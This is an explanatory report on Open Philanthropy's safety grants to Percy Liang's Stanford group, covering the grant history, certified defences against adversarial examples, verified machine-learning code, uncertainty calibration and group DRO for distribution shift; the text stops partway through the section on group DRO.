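# Open Philanthropy's safety grants to Percy Liang's Stanford group, and the group's move to evaluating foundation models

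## The grants: what was paid, when and for what

Between 2017 and 2024, the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy made five grants, totalling $6,049,600, to work led by Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on machine learning. The money came from the funder's programme on "potential risks from advanced AI". Much of that programme funds AI safety, which is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, especially where a failure could do harm on a very large scale.

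At the start of those seven years, Liang's group studied why models that score well in the laboratory fail on slightly unusual inputs. In 2021 the group coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, and Stanford opened a Center for Research on Foundation Models with Liang as its director. After that the group put much of its effort into measurement. It built HELM, which runs language models through many tests; an index that scores AI companies on how much they disclose; and tests of how well AI agents can hack. It also released its own models for anyone to download, which some people in AI safety regard as a risk in itself.

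### Why a funder went looking for professors

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017, a month after the first large grant to Liang. Its staff investigate possible grants and then "recommend" them, and most of the money has come from Good Ventures. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

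Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme in 2017 and investigated the grant to Liang, explained the reasoning in a talk that year. He put the chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, at more than 10 per cent by 2036. He thought an early arrival would go better if a professional field had already spent years on the problem, so Open Philanthropy set out to build that field. Dewey admitted that nobody there was sure how to do this for policy, because no academic discipline already had the right people. Technical work looked easier, because machine-learning departments were full of people with the right skills who were working on other things.

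Getting researchers to switch to AI safety was a chicken-and-egg problem. Students need a professor who will host them, the topic needs students who want to work on it, and everyone needs workshops to learn which questions matter. Funding a senior academic solves part of this, since a grant usually covers some of the professor's time and most of the time of several students. Dewey also thought such grants were among the best ways to get experts ready in time if transformative AI arrived soon, because doctoral students already had many of the necessary skills. On this reasoning, a grant's main product is trained researchers, and its published papers show only part of what the funder hoped to buy.

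Dewey called the method "relationship-based". He said Open Philanthropy's interests were a little unusual and hard to explain, so its staff talked at length with each professor before settling on a project. Small planning grants paid for the professors' time in those talks. Liang received his, for $25,000, in March 2017. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*, it was meant to let him spend significant time on the funder's process for deciding about a much larger grant.

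The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had already backed Liang's project "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness". Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, lists the project at $255,160. Open Philanthropy also gave $1,186,000 to the institute's programme. The total of $6,049,600 leaves out any part of that $1,186,000 that reached Liang.

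Open Philanthropy gave Liang's lab far less than it gave OpenAI. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Holden Karnofsky put the funder's AI giving for 2017 at about $40 million, of which $30 million went to OpenAI. Three technical safety grants, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berkeley AI Research and Liang's lab, totaled another $6.5 million, and Liang's lab received about a fifth of that.

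### The five grants

| Awarded | Amount | Period | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $25,000 | none given | Liang's time during the funder's decision on a larger grant |
| May 2017 | $1,337,600 | four years, from July 2017 | Research on AI safety and alignment by Liang and three graduate students |
| November 2021 | $1,500,000 | three years | Research on AI safety and alignment led by Liang |
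| April 2023 | $250,000 | none given | An additional engineer for HELM |
| July 2024 | $2,937,000 | none given | A benchmark for the cybersecurity capabilities of AI agents |
| **Total** | **$6,049,600** | | |

"Alignment" in the table means making an AI system pursue the goals its operators intend. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The grant for the 2024 benchmark makes up 49 per cent of the total.

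No later grant to Liang is known. Open Philanthropy's list of 25 AI grants, several with 2025 in their titles, includes none to him. The list predates Open Philanthropy's change of name, so it would not include any grant made since. Stanford continued to receive money for other people's work. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* records $743,500 in April 2025 for Christopher Potts, who leads research there on how models work internally.

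### What the 2017 grant was for

The 2017 grant's topics involve some machine-learning terms. A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable values, called parameters. In training, a computer runs the model on many examples, the training data, often with the right answer attached (a photograph and the word "cat"), and adjusts the parameters to bring the model's answers closer to the right ones. A high score on those examples is weak evidence that the model will do well on new ones, because a model with enough parameters can memorise them. Researchers therefore score it on separate examples, the test data, which they don't use in training. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right, so a model that correctly labels 9,400 out of 10,000 test photographs has an accuracy of 94 per cent.

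That number can mislead in two ways. Researchers often make the test data by splitting one collection at random, so the test data resembles the training data more than real-world data does. Accuracy is also an average, so the 600 mistakes might be scattered at random, or they might include every photograph taken at night. An adversary can also hunt for failures on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Dewey's talk used the standard illustration, a doctored picture of a panda, and he added that this kind of fragility is not a full picture of misalignment.

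Open Philanthropy explained why it counted such work as safety research when it made a separate $100,000 gift to the Stanford security researcher Dan Boneh and his student Florian Tramer. It wrote that machine-learning security examines how models behave in the worst case, and that it considered this a promising way to ensure that models do the right thing in general, not just on familiar inputs.

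The fullest account of the Liang grant is Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, which Dewey reviewed but did not write. It places the award among a number of planned grants to top AI researchers, with three goals: to build a pipeline of younger researchers, to make progress on technical problems, and to establish AI safety further as a field. Liang had submitted a description of the problems he wanted to work on, and expected to start with some of these four:

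- Robustness against adversarial attacks, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not flip the model's answer.
- Verification of the implementation of machine-learning systems, which means checking that the code really does what the mathematics on paper requires.
- "Knowing what you don't know". A model is calibrated if it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence, and a calibrated model can hand over the cases it is unsure of.
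- Supervision in natural language, where a person uses a dialogue in English, or in some engineered language, to tell a system what its goals are.

These match the two priorities in Dewey's talk fairly well. The first three belong under what he called reliability. He worried that a system would be trained on only a narrow range of the situations it would later face. The fourth is close to reward learning, which tries to have systems learn from people the many goals that nobody can write down as a simple measure.

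Liang thought researchers could make progress on the listed topics that experiments would confirm. He also thought the principles they found were reasonably likely to matter for catastrophic risks from much more advanced systems, though Open Philanthropy conceded that this would be far harder to evaluate. Researchers can test whether a defence against altered images works, but they have to judge whether the lesson will apply to a system that does not yet exist. The case for treating the grant as a safety grant rests on that judgement. Liang's further argument depends less on it. He said the work would show how existing research on reliable machine learning relates to the larger risks, and so might attract more and better researchers to work on them.

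The grant paid for only part of the group's work. Liang planned to spend about 20 per cent of his research time on the agenda, and the money, roughly $320,000 to $350,000 a year, would support about three graduate students. Open Philanthropy had said the month before, in its review of the Future of Life Institute programme, that it would expect one graduate student to cost more than $60,000 a year. By that measure, the three students would take up more than half of the annual sum.

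Open Philanthropy said openly that its staff and Liang disagreed about which problems and approaches were the most important and promising. The staff put this down largely to differing intuitions and said they could easily imagine coming round to Liang's view. Liang had already talked Dewey out of his doubts about one line of research. They did not say which topics they doubted. They left Liang's directions relatively open instead of negotiating a fixed agenda, and planned to bring him together with their advisers, other grantees and other AI labs in the hope that the disagreements would shrink. They were "highly confident" that Liang understood and shared their interests and values. The grant therefore rested more on confidence in Liang than on the four topics, and the published terms did not prevent him from moving to very large language models when his interests later changed.

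Two technical advisers, whom Open Philanthropy did not name, reviewed the proposal. Both were largely positive, though they disagreed with Liang and with each other about the value of some parts. Jacob Steinhardt, then one of Liang's doctoral students, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers on AI safety at the time. It is not publicly known whether he was one of the two reviewers, but few people could judge such a proposal, and the funder's advisers and grantees overlapped.

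Open Philanthropy planned to talk with Liang in depth about every six months, and more loosely about once a month if both sides had time. Its staff wanted to know how the research was going, whether the team's view of its problems or its priorities had changed, and whether the funder could help in other ways. At the end of the four years, Open Philanthropy would decide whether to renew the grant based on the technical advisers' evaluation of the work, Liang's proposed next steps, and how well the programme had brought students into the field. The staff were optimistic, and thought the most likely reason not to renew would be that Liang had decided alignment research did not suit him or his students. None of these criteria had a set threshold. Outsiders can count students and read papers, but the advisers' evaluation was private, and the only public sign of its result is that a second grant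 followed.

### How the later grants differ

The second grant, in November 2021, came four months after the first was due to end. It paid $500,000 a year, about 50% more than the first. Open Philanthropy explained in three sentences that it hoped the money would speed up technical progress and help build a pipeline of younger researchers for alignment. These were two of its three goals from 2017. It no longer mentioned the third, establishing AI safety as a field, perhaps because the field was better established by 2021. It also gave no list of topics, no figures for Liang's time or the number of students, and no account of the old disagreements or the results of the renewal tests. The group had turned to foundation models by then, and it is unclear from the explanation whether Open Philanthropy was funding that work or more of the earlier robustness work.

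The 2023 grant was narrower. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Language Model Evaluations* records $250,000 for HELM, to pay for an additional engineer. The word "additional" means that HELM already had a team, so the grant enlarged a project that others had helped to start.

Open Philanthropy made the 2024 grant through a request for proposals, whereas in 2017 it had asked Liang which problems he wanted to work on. The request sought projects that would test AI agents, meaning large language models (LLMs) that can use tools and carry out a task over many steps, on "consequential real-world tasks". The grant was the largest of the five, but its full entry, Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*, is only two sentences long. The summary line describes a benchmark for "cyberoffense" capabilities, while the text beneath uses the broader word "cybersecurity". Through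 the same request, Open Philanthropy also awarded $880,000 for Liang's colleague Tatsunori Hashimoto to test how well agents come up with ideas for machine-learning research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*.

Open Philanthropy gave $2,862,600, including the planning grant, for research whose direction Liang could largely set, and $3,187,000 for evaluating models. The evaluation money was slightly more than half of the total for Liang's work, and all of it came after the start of 2023.

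### Money that reached the group by other routes

In August 2021 Open Philanthropy also made two awards of $330,792 each to Stanford for the early-career researchers Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras. The total above excludes these awards because they were for the two researchers' own work. Including them would bring it to $6,711,184. Santurkar was a postdoctoral researcher with Liang, Hashimoto and Tengyu Ma. Open Philanthropy said Tsipras's three-year award was for research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

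Open Philanthropy also supported doctoral students through fellowships. Aditi Raghunathan, a second-year student of Liang's, was one of seven fellows chosen from more than 180 applicants, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. The class was to receive about $1,245,000 over five years, an average of a little under $180,000 each. A paper by Raghunathan and Liang from those years could therefore have been supported by both his grant and her fellowship.

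Open Philanthropy then funded several of Liang's former students in their next posts. In August 2021 it gave the University of Southern California $320,000 over three years for Robin Jia's work on robustness, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. The same month it funded Raghunathan's postdoctoral research at Berkeley, an award it lists at $87,829. When Raghunathan became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, Open Philanthropy reports giving the university a further $343,235 over three years. It also gave Steinhardt's group at Berkeley $1,111,000 over three years for students working on robustness, learning human values and related problems. The four awards total $1,862,064. This continued support suggests that the funder valued the Stanford group's role in training researchers.

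### Tying a paper to a grant

Most research papers end with acknowledgements that name their funders. These are the usual evidence that a grant contributed to a paper, and they are better evidence than matching dates and names. Liang meant to spend only a fifth of his research time on the 2017 agenda, so a paper his group wrote between 2017 and 2021 did not necessarily come from the grant.

An acknowledgement shows that the funder supported at least one author during the work. It rarely shows how much of the cost the funder covered, and authors often thank several funders together. It also cannot show that the work would not have happened without the grant. A professor may use a new grant for a project that another source would have funded, then spend the freed money on a second project. The grant then appears in the first project's acknowledgements, though it made the second project possible.

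Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in the *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that they had grown more worried about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. They had also tried to work out which projects depended on Open Philanthropy's contribution. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the line for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, which is unusually good evidence that they depended on its money. The staff were still not certain, because without that money the institute might have trimmed the other grants and funded some of the eight anyway.

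The effect of Liang's 2017 grant is harder to trace than that of the two evaluation grants. He already had funding for closely related work before Open Philanthropy's first large grant, and he ran an established lab at a rich university, so some of the robustness research would very probably have gone ahead without it. The grant may have changed how much of this research the lab did, how many students worked on it, and whether they thought it was relevant to the dangers of advanced AI. The 2023 grant paid for an engineer on a project that Open Philanthropy named, and in 2024 Open Philanthropy advertised for benchmarks and funded one. That benchmark tests how well AI can hack, and a funder with different concerns might also have paid for such a test.

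## Provable defences against adversarial examples, and the rest of the 2017 agenda

Robustness against adversarial attacks was first on Liang's 2017 list and produced the clearest results of the four topics. In *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) and *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), Liang and his students Raghunathan and Steinhardt showed how to produce a proof, which they call a certificate, that a small neural network will classify an image correctly however an attacker alters it within fixed limits. Most earlier defences were supported only by test results, and attackers kept finding ways round them.

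### Why defences kept failing

An image classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can compute its gradient, a list of how much a small change to each pixel would raise the score of a wrong class. The simplest attack, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, moves every pixel one small step in the direction that raises that score. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Researchers usually limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most ε (epsilon), on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

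The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which the model is attacked during training and taught the right answers for the altered images. Models trained against the Fast Gradient Sign Method resisted it, but stronger attacks then beat them. Raghunathan and colleagues recount that attackers broke another proposed defence within five days.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a common reason for the failures. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand an attacker who knows everything about the model. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, for instance by adding random steps or operations with no usable slope. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, but the adversarial examples still exist, and the researchers found them by approximating the gradient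 or working around the obstacle. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), six of the seven defences, taken on their own, kept between 0 and 9 per cent accuracy under attack, and the other kept 55 per cent.

Testing against known attacks can't end this cycle, because it can't rule out stronger attacks. If the best known attack fools a model on 16 images out of 100, the best possible attack fools at least 16 and might fool all 100. In principle, a defender can find the exact number with formal-verification software that checks every possible attack. In 2018 this could take several hours or longer for a single image, even on a network with about 100 hidden units (the calculating elements between input and output).

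A certificate instead relies on an upper bound, a number that the worst case cannot exceed. If the bound is too pessimistic, the defender will fail to certify some safe images. But no later attack can overturn a certificate, because the bound covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### The linear case

The idea is simplest for a linear classifier choosing between two classes. Let f(x) be the wrong class's lead over the right one on image x, so that the classifier is correct when f(x) is negative. A linear classifier computes f(x) by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker replaces x with x′, the lead changes by the sum of each pixel's weight times that pixel's change. No pixel can change by more than ε, so pixel i can add at most ε|wᵢ|. Adding these up gives

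f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored.

Suppose the wrong class's lead is f(x) = −1.2 and ‖w‖₁ = 8. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can raise the lead by at most 0.8, to −0.4, which is still negative, so the image is certified. With ε = 0.2, the lead could rise by 1.6, to +0.4, so the image is not certified. The lead could reach zero at ε = 0.15.

For a linear classifier the bound is exact. An attacker reaches it by changing every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction, which depends on the sign of the pixel's weight. A successful attack therefore exists at ε = 0.2, as long as these changes keep every pixel within its valid range. The example also shows why changes too faint to notice can matter. Images in MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits the group used for its experiments, have 784 pixels, so a total weight of 8 averages only about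 0.01 per pixel, but all 784 changes push the classifier's score in the same direction.

### From a linear classifier to a neural network

Raghunathan and colleagues extended this bound to a network with one hidden layer. Such a network multiplies the pixels by a weight matrix W to get one number for each hidden unit. Each unit applies a simple function to its number, commonly the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A second set of weights combines the results into class scores, and v is the wrong class's weights minus the right class's.

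Hidden units switch on and off as the image changes, so f is steeper in some places than in others. Putting the gradient at x into the linear formula gives only an estimate, because f may be almost flat at x and steep a short distance away. Several failed defences had trained the network to be flat at the training images but left it steep nearby. The 2018 method turns the estimate into a true bound in three steps, and a fourth step makes the bound useful.

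**The gradient bound.** Imagine moving in a straight line from x to x′. The total change in f is the slope added up along the way, and it cannot exceed what the steepest slope in the whole permitted region would give:

f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁

Here ∇f is the gradient, and the maximum runs over every image within ε of x. This is the linear formula with the steepest gradient in place of w. Finding the steepest gradient exactly is, in general, too hard.

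In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s, where s lists the slope of each hidden unit (0 if a ReLU is off, 1 if it is on). The image affects the gradient only through s, so Raghunathan and colleagues let s take any values between 0 and 1, whether or not a real image could produce them. They also used the fact that ‖z‖₁ is the largest value of t·z when every entry of t lies between −1 and 1. The task is then to maximise tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s over s and t, which is a quadratic programme because it multiplies unknowns together. Allowing impossible values of s can make the bound too high, but never too low.

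The quadratic problem closely resembles MAXCUT, which asks how to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. MAXCUT is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a good approximation in 1995, and the Stanford group borrowed its main idea, the semidefinite relaxation.

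Put all the unknowns into one list y, and write out the table P of all their pairwise products. The quantity to maximise is a plain weighted sum of the entries of P. The difficulty lies in the requirement that P must come from a single list of numbers. The relaxation drops that requirement and keeps two weaker ones: the diagonal entries of P may not exceed 1, and P must be positive semidefinite, which means roughly that its entries could be products of arrows in a space of many dimensions instead of products of ordinary numbers. Standard software can solve this looser problem, because the permitted tables form a convex set, in which a search can't get stuck at a false peak. Every table that was allowed before is still allowed, so the new maximum is at least as high as the old one. The result is

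f(x′) ≤ f(x) + (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩

where M is a matrix built from the network's weights and ⟨M, P⟩ is the weighted sum. The maximum does not depend on the image. The group had to solve one problem for each of the 45 pairs of digits, at about ten minutes each, and could then certify any image with a little arithmetic.

On ordinary networks this bound was still too loose to prove much, so the group trained a network to make the bound small. Solving a semidefinite problem at every training step would have taken far too long. But each of these maximisation problems has a corresponding minimisation problem, its dual, and any trial solution to the dual gives a valid upper bound. The group adjusted a trial solution along with the network's weights, so the network had a valid certificate at every stage of training. The main computation was finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which is fast.

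Training on an upper bound also avoids a problem with adversarial training. A network trained against one attack can improve its score by becoming harder for that attack to search, without becoming safer. An upper bound overstates the worst-case loss where it is loose, so training tends to move the network away from those places.

### What the two papers proved

The first paper's network, which had 500 hidden units, misclassified 4.2 per cent of unaltered MNIST digits. Its certificate guaranteed that no attack with ε = 0.1 could raise the error above 35 per cent. The PGD attack raised it to about 16 per cent, so the true worst case lay between 16 and 35 per cent. An adversarially trained network of the same shape had an error of 11 per cent under PGD and may well have been more robust, but its certificate was too loose to prove it.

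Zico Kolter and Eric Wong at Carnegie Mellon independently reached a similar result at almost the same time, using linear programmes, a simpler kind of optimisation problem. Their method also worked on deeper networks, and they used it to certify a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, at no more than 5.7 per cent error. Raghunathan and colleagues were among the first to train networks with certificates of this kind, but theirs was not the strongest result that year.

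The follow-up paper dropped the gradient bound and described the ReLU directly. If u is a unit's input and z its output, then z = max(u, 0) is equivalent to three conditions: z ≥ 0, z ≥ u and z(z − u) = 0. The last condition means that z is either 0 or u, and the first two mean that it is the larger. The same relaxation applies to these conditions, now for networks with any number of layers. The new bound also takes the particular image into account, whereas the old one had to hold for all possible inputs.

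The semidefinite relaxation gives tighter bounds than linear programmes because it treats hidden units together. Raghunathan and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each between −ε and ε, and two units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The sum of the two outputs can never exceed 2ε. A linear relaxation handles each unit separately, so it allows both to be large at once and gives a bound of 3ε. The semidefinite relaxation accounts for both units depending on the same inputs, and its bound is about 2.4ε. They also proved that, for random weights and equal numbers of inputs and hidden units, the linear bound exceeds the semidefinite one by a factor that grows as the square root of the number of hidden units.

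They then ran three kinds of certificate on three networks, using the same 1,000 test images and ε = 0.1. The figures are the share of images each method failed to certify, with the error under PGD for comparison.

| | Network trained on the first paper's certificate | Network trained on Wong and Kolter's linear bound | Four-layer network with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under PGD | 15% | 18% | 9% |
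| New semidefinite certificate | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Linear-programme certificate | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| First paper's certificate | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The bound for the first paper's network fell from 35 to 20 per cent without any change to the network, so much of the earlier gap came from the proof method. The new certificate also worked on all three networks, though none had been trained against it, whereas the older certificates failed almost completely on networks that had not been trained for them. Some of the remaining gap may be real weakness in the networks. After the PGD attack, the right answer led its nearest rival by an average of 4.5 points on certified images but only 1.2 on uncertified ones, and a stronger attack might cause the networks to misclassify some of the uncertified images.

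Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake, working at the same time, took a different approach and made exact search much faster. They certified convolutional versions of the second and third networks at 4.4 and 7.2 per cent error, but on the first paper's network their certified error was 30 per cent, compared with the group's 20 per cent.

The follow-up paper lists partial support from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Steinhardt also had fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and the National Science Foundation. The preprint of the first paper has no acknowledgements. An initial version of that paper was public shortly before Kolter and Wong's came out in November 2017, at most about four months after the Open Philanthropy grant began, so Liang's group had probably started the work with other funding.

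### Limits, and where certification stands now

Raghunathan and colleagues acknowledged several limits. The networks were small and fully connected, and the solvers of the day could not handle convolutional networks of useful size. The new certificate required a separate calculation for each image, which took about 25 minutes on average on a four-core processor. It also covered only attacks that change each pixel by a small amount. Real attackers often make visible but inconspicuous changes, such as putting a sticker on an object, and text can be reworded without changing its meaning. No one had a good mathematical definition of these attacks, which is needed to prove a bound.

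Zhang's *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) studied a slightly modified version of the attack problem and proved that the follow-up's relaxation is exact for a single hidden layer under mild assumptions. With several layers, the relaxation is usually too cautious, which is discouraging for larger models.

Researchers still use the 500-unit network from 2018 as a test case. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, ran the semidefinite certificate on it again and certified 86 per cent of images of handwritten digits, at an average of 329 minutes each. The 2018 timing was far shorter, though the two timings may not cover the same work. The 2026 paper's own method is faster and applies the semidefinite condition only to selected pairs of units. It certified 52 per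 cent of images at 0.31 minutes each, while a linear programme certified 12 per cent. The paper also combined the methods, trying the faster ones first for each wrong digit and using the semidefinite certificate only where those failed. This also certified 86 per cent, at 45 minutes per image.

Training for certificates has made more progress. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports some of the best results so far on three standard image collections. These include CIFAR-10, which holds small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet, which has more classes and is harder. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves safe.

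| Images | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% |

On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the first paper had guaranteed 65 per cent accuracy, and that problem is now close to solved. But on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, the best certified accuracy with ε = 8/255 (about 0.03) is only 40.39 per cent, from a network with a special architecture. That ε allows only a tiny change to an image. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), CIFAR-10 images from different classes are at least about 0.21 apart.

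Making a network certifiable also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Melis and colleagues began with an adversarially trained network that correctly classified 73.55 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 41.99 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The certifiable version of the network was almost 20 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images and about five points less accurate under attack.

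The leading methods now draw more on the 2018 idea of training on an upper bound than on the semidefinite bound. They combine adversarial training with a crude bound that tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Researchers have repeatedly found that tighter bounds, such as linear relaxations, make worse training objectives, probably because they are harder to optimise. A tight bound is still useful for checking a network after training, which is how Maleki and colleagues use it.

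Network size remains the biggest obstacle. The standard test networks in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) have between 512 and 6,756 hidden units, and the field's annual contest uses similar benchmarks. Large language models have billions of parameters, and attacks on them are not limited to small changes to a known input. In 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues hoped for "finally closing the chapter on adversarial vulnerabilities in the visual domain", but eight years later the problem remains unsolved even for ordinary photographs. The work answered a well-posed question, but it has not produced guarantees for the kind of system that worried Open Philanthropy.

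### The other three topics

**Verified code.** The group's main paper on this topic came out before the grant began. Bugs in machine-learning software are hard to spot, because a model that trains badly may just have noisy data or poor settings. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) wrote their software in Lean, a proof assistant that lets people write code and proofs together and checks the proofs mechanically. The programmer states as a theorem what the code should do, then tries to prove it. In their toy example, a programmer needs the derivative of log(1 + eˣ) and wrongly writes 1/(1 + eˣ). The proof then requires showing that 1/(1 + eˣ) equals eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is false. The right-hand side is the correct derivative.

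They used this method to build Certigrad, a system that computes the gradients for training a model, including models with random steps. They proved that its gradients are correct on average. In a test on MNIST, a model trained as well in Certigrad as in TensorFlow, Google's widely used software, and each pass through the data took only 7 per cent longer. The proof assumes that numbers are perfectly precise, which they aren't on a computer, and that an outside library multiplies matrices correctly. It also guarantees only that the code computes what its designers specified, so a model trained with correct code could still learn the wrong goal.

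The paper appeared in June 2017, a month before the grant period started, and acknowledges only a Future of Life Institute grant. Open Philanthropy's money therefore did not produce it, but the paper is evidence that Liang was already working on the topic. Others have since taken up the approach. *TorchLean* (2026) provides tools for building, running and verifying neural networks in the current version of Lean. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) combines the approach with certificates by proving that the certifying program is correct. Its certified accuracy is 0.3 percentage points below that of the best unverified alternative on MNIST and about 30 points below on CIFAR-10.

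It is unclear what the grant achieved on natural-language supervision. Liang had planned to start with only some of the four topics, so he may have put his effort elsewhere. People now give AI systems instructions in plain English every day, but this isn't evidence that the grant succeeded, because that ability came mostly from training large language models on huge amounts of text and then on human feedback.

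**Knowing what you don't know.** This topic led to a solid result that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), Ananya Kumar, Liang and Tengyu Ma showed that a popular way of making models' confidence trustworthy works less well than researchers had reported. Researchers usually correct a badly calibrated model by passing its confidence through a smooth function. The corrected model can output any number between 0 and 1, and hardly any exact number comes up often enough to check, so researchers group the outputs into bins and compare average confidence with average accuracy in each bin.

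That comparison can hide errors. Suppose a model reports 65 per cent confidence on half the images in a bin and is right on 75 per cent of them, and does the reverse on the other half. Both averages are 70 per cent, although the model is off by ten points on each half. Kumar and colleagues proved that binning can only lower the measured error. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the usual 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

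Their method fits the smooth function first and then replaces the outputs in each bin with their average, so the model can report only a fixed set of values and anyone can check each one. Histogram binning, the older way of getting checkable values, uses the average of the actual right and wrong answers in each bin. Ignoring constants, with B possible values and a target error of e, histogram binning needs about B/e² examples and the new method about B + 1/e². For 100 values and an error of 0.05, that is 40,000 examples against 500. In tests with 100 bins, the new method's calibration error was 35 per cent lower than histogram binning's on CIFAR-10 and five times lower on ImageNet. They also showed that a formula from weather forecasting measures the remaining error with fewer examples, and released the methods as a free software library.

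Kumar and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a Stanford Graduate Fellowship and the Toyota Research Institute in their acknowledgements. They left open whether a model can stay calibrated when it is used on data that differs from the data used to correct it. A small labelled sample of the new data is enough to correct the model again, but they had no answer for cases without labels.

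## Research on distribution shift: group DRO and the WILDS benchmark

A model can do well on data like its training data, and even have certificates to prove it, but still fail on different data. Researchers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on a distribution shift. These shifts can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks the model, as when one hospital stains its tissue samples differently from another or a wildlife camera faces a different patch of forest.

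Liang's 2017 list did not mention distribution shift by name, though the topic is close to Dewey's worry about systems trained on too narrow a range of situations. Open Philanthropy's contribution is easier to trace here than in the work on certificates, because the three most important papers, published between 2019 and 2021, all list an Open Philanthropy award as a funding source in their acknowledgements.

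### How a good average hides a failing group

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto, Liang and a colleague built a dataset that makes the problem easy to see. They pasted birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds, and the model had to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear over an ocean or a lake and 95 per cent of the landbirds in a forest. The rest have the other type of background.

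The Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A model that relied only on the background would be right on 4,555 images, or 95 per cent, and wrong on all 240 mismatched images. The link between bird and background is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds for most of the training data but has nothing to do with the right answer.

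Worst-group accuracy exposes this kind of failure. The researcher divides the data into groups, here the four combinations of bird and background, measures accuracy on each, and reports the lowest. The Waterbirds test set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, so that the rare groups have enough images to measure. To compute average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data.

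They ran ordinary training first, which lowers the model's average loss (the loss is a number for how wrong the model is on an example). Their image network scored 97.3 per cent on average and 60.0 per cent on its worst group. They found the same pattern on two other datasets:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the model has to say whether the person has blond hair. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.8 per cent on average and 41.1 per cent on the worst group.
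- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs with words like "never" in the second sentence are usually contradictions, so a model can lean on those words. It scored 82.5 per cent on average and 65.7 per cent on the worst group.

### Training for the worst group

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst of a set of possible test distributions instead of the training distribution. If the set includes every distribution within some distance of the training data, the model is trained for cases that would never come up. Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO, which considers only mixtures of known groups, such as a test set with many more waterbirds on land. Other researchers had already proposed group DRO but had mostly applied it to models too simple to fit their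 training data perfectly.

Write L_g(θ) for the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ. Group DRO chooses θ to

minimise max_g L_g(θ)

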